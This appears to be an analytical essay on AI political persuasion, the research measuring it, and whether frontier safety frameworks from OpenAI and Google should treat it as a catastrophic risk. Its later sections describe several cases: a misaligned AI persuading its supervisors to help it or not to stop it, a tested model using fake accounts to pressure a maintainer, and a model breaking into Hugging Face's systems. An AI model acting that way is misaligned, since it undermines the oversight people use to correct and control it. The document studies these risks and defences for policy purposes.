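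Another proposal, UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill*, would extend the ban on political advertising on television and radio to online audio and video services such as YouTube. The Lords had yet to consider it. It would not cover typed conversations, because it applies only to audio and video.

A British party could lawfully run a chatbot that argues for its housing policy with every voter willing to talk, however persuasive the chatbot was. Leaving much of this legal gap open seems right, because parties exist partly to change people's minds and a rule against doing so effectively would be hard to defend. Rules would be better aimed at persuasion that misleads people or hides its source.

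### Which remedies fit the findings

If AI persuades by supplying facts, requiring those facts to be true is an obvious remedy. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this remedy in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI, which argued either for or against it. The researchers measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The experiments had no control group, because in earlier studies people who chatted about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

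The table shows the results when researchers told the AI to argue for the theory. The first three rows come from separate experiments with GPT-4o, and the last four from a single experiment that compared newer models.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
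| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o did almost nothing to reduce its persuasiveness when it argued for conspiracy theories, but telling it to use only accurate arguments removed roughly two thirds of the effect. The instruction did not measurably reduce its persuasiveness when it argued against conspiracy theories. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the model told to be accurate failed to promote the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories without that instruction, so developers can evidently build this resistance into a model.

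Requiring models to be accurate would do less to limit persuasion on ordinary political issues. Nearly all the theories were false, so a model that had to be accurate soon ran short of claims it could make. On taxes or immigration, both sides have plenty of facts to cite, so an accuracy rule would make political persuasion more honest without necessarily making it weaker.

Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o could mislead people by presenting true facts out of context, and a claim-by-claim check would not catch this. Anyone running an open model could also ignore a rule requiring that instruction by leaving it out.

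Corrections worked well in the same experiments. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people who had talked with the unsafeguarded GPT-4o believed the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. But the researchers knew whom they had misled and what the AI had told them, and an election regulator would not.

Labels telling people that they are dealing with an AI have so far done little to reduce persuasion. The participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments seem to have known they were talking to an AI, and they were persuaded anyway. Labels may still be worth having, because people have a reasonable interest in knowing whether a message comes from a real person. The service has to provide them, though, since models' answers are not reliable when users ask whether they are AI. People running covert operations will not label their messages, so identifying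 those messages depends on detection, which ministers have said is unreliable.

Limits on automated accounts would address reach more directly. If the main obstacle to persuasion is getting people's attention, a rule that makes it expensive to run thousands of fake accounts should do more than a rule about what those accounts may say. It could prevent cases like the Zurich experiment, in which the AI got its audience by posing as ordinary forum members. It would also burden some real users, because the surest way to show that an account belongs to a human is to check someone's identity, and some people have good reasons to stay anonymous.

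## Should persuasion count as a catastrophic risk?

Persuasion on its own probably doesn't meet the criteria OpenAI adopted in April 2025. Nobody has shown how a persuasive chatbot would cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But those criteria don't explain why OpenAI also left persuasion off its second list, which is for risks that need more research. Google DeepMind and the EU's Code of Practice do list manipulation, though listing it doesn't always lead to testing for it.

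### What OpenAI removed

The first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) published in December, tracked the risks from cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion, and graded each from low to critical. The persuasion scale compared models with human persuaders, because strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort and a model could produce it at almost no cost.

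| Level | The model is as persuasive as | Why it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece, or a chat with a random person | It would be like hiring a huge, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Someone able to get almost anyone to act against their own interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

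OpenAI could release a model only if its rating, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower. Today's models exceed the description of medium, since AI beat even skilled human persuaders in the Human Influence team's contest. It is hard to say whether any model has reached high. A country-wide change agent presumably relies on fame, allies and timing as well as skill in conversation, and a 14-minute chat tests only that skill.

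OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the Tracked Categories to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm.
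- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could plausibly reach the scale just given.
- Net new: nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale and cost or with the same kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

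OpenAI says persuasion does not meet these criteria but doesn't specify which ones. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that replaced the persuasion category. Under its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. It also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse, including influence operations (coordinated and usually covert campaigns to shift opinion). None of these measures commits OpenAI to assessing how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

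OpenAI's framework still covers one part of its old persuasion category. In 2023 that category included social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. Social engineering now falls under "Long-range Autonomy", a research category for models that can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The framework therefore covers persuasion used as a step in another attack, such as getting an engineer to reveal a password, but not persuading voters to reject a treaty.

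### Persuasion against the five criteria

Persuasion meets the plausibility test, which requires only an identifiable route to severe harm. OpenAI itself described one in 2023, through elections and the control of states. In the team's experiments, AI changed people's opinions and got them to sign real petitions, which supports the first step. The later steps, from opinions to power and from power to mass harm, are supported only by argument.

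The team's work helps most with measurability. Its trials are large enough to detect differences of a point or two between models, which makes them more precise than most safety tests. But OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and it is unclear what those tests should measure. In the petition experiments, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signatures.

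Google DeepMind had a similar problem measuring manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read a set of information cards. The model had a hidden goal of winning the participant over to one side. In one condition the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided information. Participants could then act on their views, including with money.

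*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports separate measurements of how often the model used manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed (its efficacy). The model manipulated most when told to, and it was least effective on health. But a model that manipulated more often was not consistently more successful. A company that only counted manipulative tactics in transcripts, which is easier than measuring efficacy, could therefore miss the models that change the most minds. Efficacy measurements, however, include changes of mind that came from honest arguments. Results also differed between subjects and countries, so a reassuring result about dietary supplements in one country is weak evidence about elections in another.

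Cost is a weaker objection than it first appears. Google based its manipulation tests for Gemini 3 Pro on these studies, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Besides quick automated tests, OpenAI's framework provides for slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies of biological risk. A persuasion trial with a few thousand people would fit in that category.

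The experiments help least in judging severity. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically inflict real harm on participants, so the stakes in these studies are small by design. What someone does with part of a £1 bonus is almost no guide to whether a country could be persuaded to go to war.

The economic threshold is easier to reach on paper. Suppose an AI campaign swung an election in a country with a $4 trillion economy, and the new government's policies then cost 2 per cent of output a year for four years:

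$$\$4\text{ trillion} \times 0.02 \times 4 = \$320\text{ billion}$$

That would meet OpenAI's definition. But voters sometimes choose governments with costly policies without AI influencing them, and economists would argue for years about how much of the loss the policies had caused. OpenAI would also have to decide which election results count as damage, and few people would want it to. Most people object to a manipulated election because it deprives voters of a fair choice, whoever wins. OpenAI's definition leaves this harm out because it counts only deaths, injuries and economic damage.

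AI mostly adds speed and volume to persuasion, and whether that makes the risk net new depends on who is doing the persuading. The campaign in the earlier worked example needed 2.4 million 15-minute conversations, or 600,000 hours, which is about a year's full-time work for 330 people. A big party could hire them, and Simon's figures suggest that using chatbots would cut its cost per persuaded voter by only a quarter to a half. A small group could not hire that many people and stay secret, because somebody would talk. OpenAI's wording covers new actors as well as new scale and cost, so persuasion seems to count as a net new risk when such groups use AI.

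The evidence about opinions favours OpenAI on reversibility. Most of the effect of a conversation disappears within months, and corrections work when someone knows whom to correct. But people who win an election or gain power through a brief shift in opinion can keep that power after the shift has faded. Voters in a healthy democracy can remove them at the next election, unless the winners use their time in office to rig it. Reversibility therefore depends more on a country's institutions than on the AI.

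Persuasion therefore does reasonably well on three criteria, but its potential for severe harm is unproven and its harms may or may not be reversible. That is a fair reason not to track it, but not to leave it out of the Research Categories, which OpenAI created for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Those categories include nuclear and radiological capabilities, partly because OpenAI can't fully study them outside classified settings. OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, whose harms it calls hard to predict, so an indirect route to harm can't alone disqualify a capability. The company may have decided that persuasion has no potential for severe harm, but it thought otherwise in 2023 and has not explained what changed.

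### How persuasion could become catastrophic

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics immediately objected to the removal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the fullest case in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). He thinks the only technical ground for leaving persuasion out is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts the reasoning behind that requirement, since people can get through a harm if they can deal with it after it starts. But he objects that OpenAI assumes persuasion will stay "mundane and reversible". He argues that a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince people not to stop it, and that it wasn't especially persuasive, so nobody would want to reverse the harm even if it were reversible in theory.

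Nothing in the team's results looks like this yet, and the gains from bigger models and extra claims diminish. But persuasiveness jumped between two versions of GPT-4o for reasons outsiders don't know. Frameworks exist to catch a dangerous capability early, and a company that doesn't regularly test for persuasion could miss a much bigger jump.

A second route is through whoever controls the most popular models. A chatbot company already has the audience that a campaign would have to find, and so does any government that can pressure the company. This is a serious worry, but it is an awkward argument for listing persuasion in a framework, because the developer posing the threat also writes the framework and decides whether to follow it. Regular checks by outsiders on what chatbots tell people about politics would offer better protection.

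The third route needs very few people. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might try to win over the staff who supervise it. Suppose it needs one helper among 30 employees and has a 2 per cent chance with each. Its chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why average effects are a poor guide to this risk. The AI can fail to persuade nearly every employee and still achieve its goal. It also doesn't have to compete for attention, since the employees read its output as part of their job, and it may have months to persuade them. AISI reported that in the summer of 2026 a model it was testing used fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer.

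Requiring two particular people to approve a dangerous action could be a defence. By the same arithmetic, the AI's chance of persuading both would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. This assumes that the two decide independently, and the chance would be higher if the same argument worked on both. OpenAI already partly covers the risk of an AI persuading its overseers, because another of its research categories, "Undermining Safeguards", includes deception. But a model could also persuade an overseer without lying, and a test for deception would not catch that.

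The best practical argument against listing persuasion is that it is hard to say what a developer should do about a bad result. Refusing to help with nerve agents barely affects most users, but a model can't refuse to persuade, because people use it to write job applications and charity appeals. Holding back one model would also achieve little if anyone could train an open model to do the same thing, and both OpenAI and Google allow themselves to consider other companies' models when deciding on safeguards. These are good reasons not to block a release over a few points of persuasive effect, but they aren't arguments against measuring the effect and publishing it.

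### What other lists include

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025), Flynn, King and Dragan announced Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps it. A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change a lot. The April 2026 update added lower warning levels for weapons and for misalignment, but not for manipulation.

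Google and OpenAI agree on more than their lists suggest. Google also thinks that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, so it considers very costly security measures excessive. It recommends the same protection against theft as it does for models that reach its weapons or cyberattack levels. OpenAI treats similar points as a reason to handle persuasion elsewhere. Google's conclusion seems better, because slow harm is a reason for cheaper safeguards and gives testers more time to notice a problem.

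Google was unusual in adding the category. When OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, similar frameworks at other labs, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, did not include it either, according to Mowshowitz.

OpenAI has since partly reversed course in response to regulation. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it meets the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Persuasion is still missing from OpenAI's earlier list of risks.

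The European approach defines harm more broadly, which allows it to include manipulation. A template for company frameworks from METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the same four risks. The template counts large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, so a manipulated election could qualify even if nobody died or lost money.

The case for listing persuasion is weaker under California's test than under the Preparedness Framework, even though California's thresholds are much lower. OpenAI's document gives California's threshold as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. A gradual change in public opinion would not meet that threshold, though a riot that a model incited might.

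Being on the list has not changed much in practice. OpenAI's document sets out capability levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company argues that manipulation is better handled by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. That is plausible for influence operations, which depend on what users do, but less so for how readily a model itself misleads people. A developer could test before launch whether its model will promote conspiracy theories on request. Models varied widely in this respect in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

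OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but apparently not because of persuasion. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, appeared to be reaching the critical level for cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI responded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) with changes to monitoring, alignment and security, and promised that changes to the framework would follow. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was under way by then. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the April 2025 version, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra's launch did not mention persuasion. OpenAI had apparently not published a new version of the framework by early December 2026.
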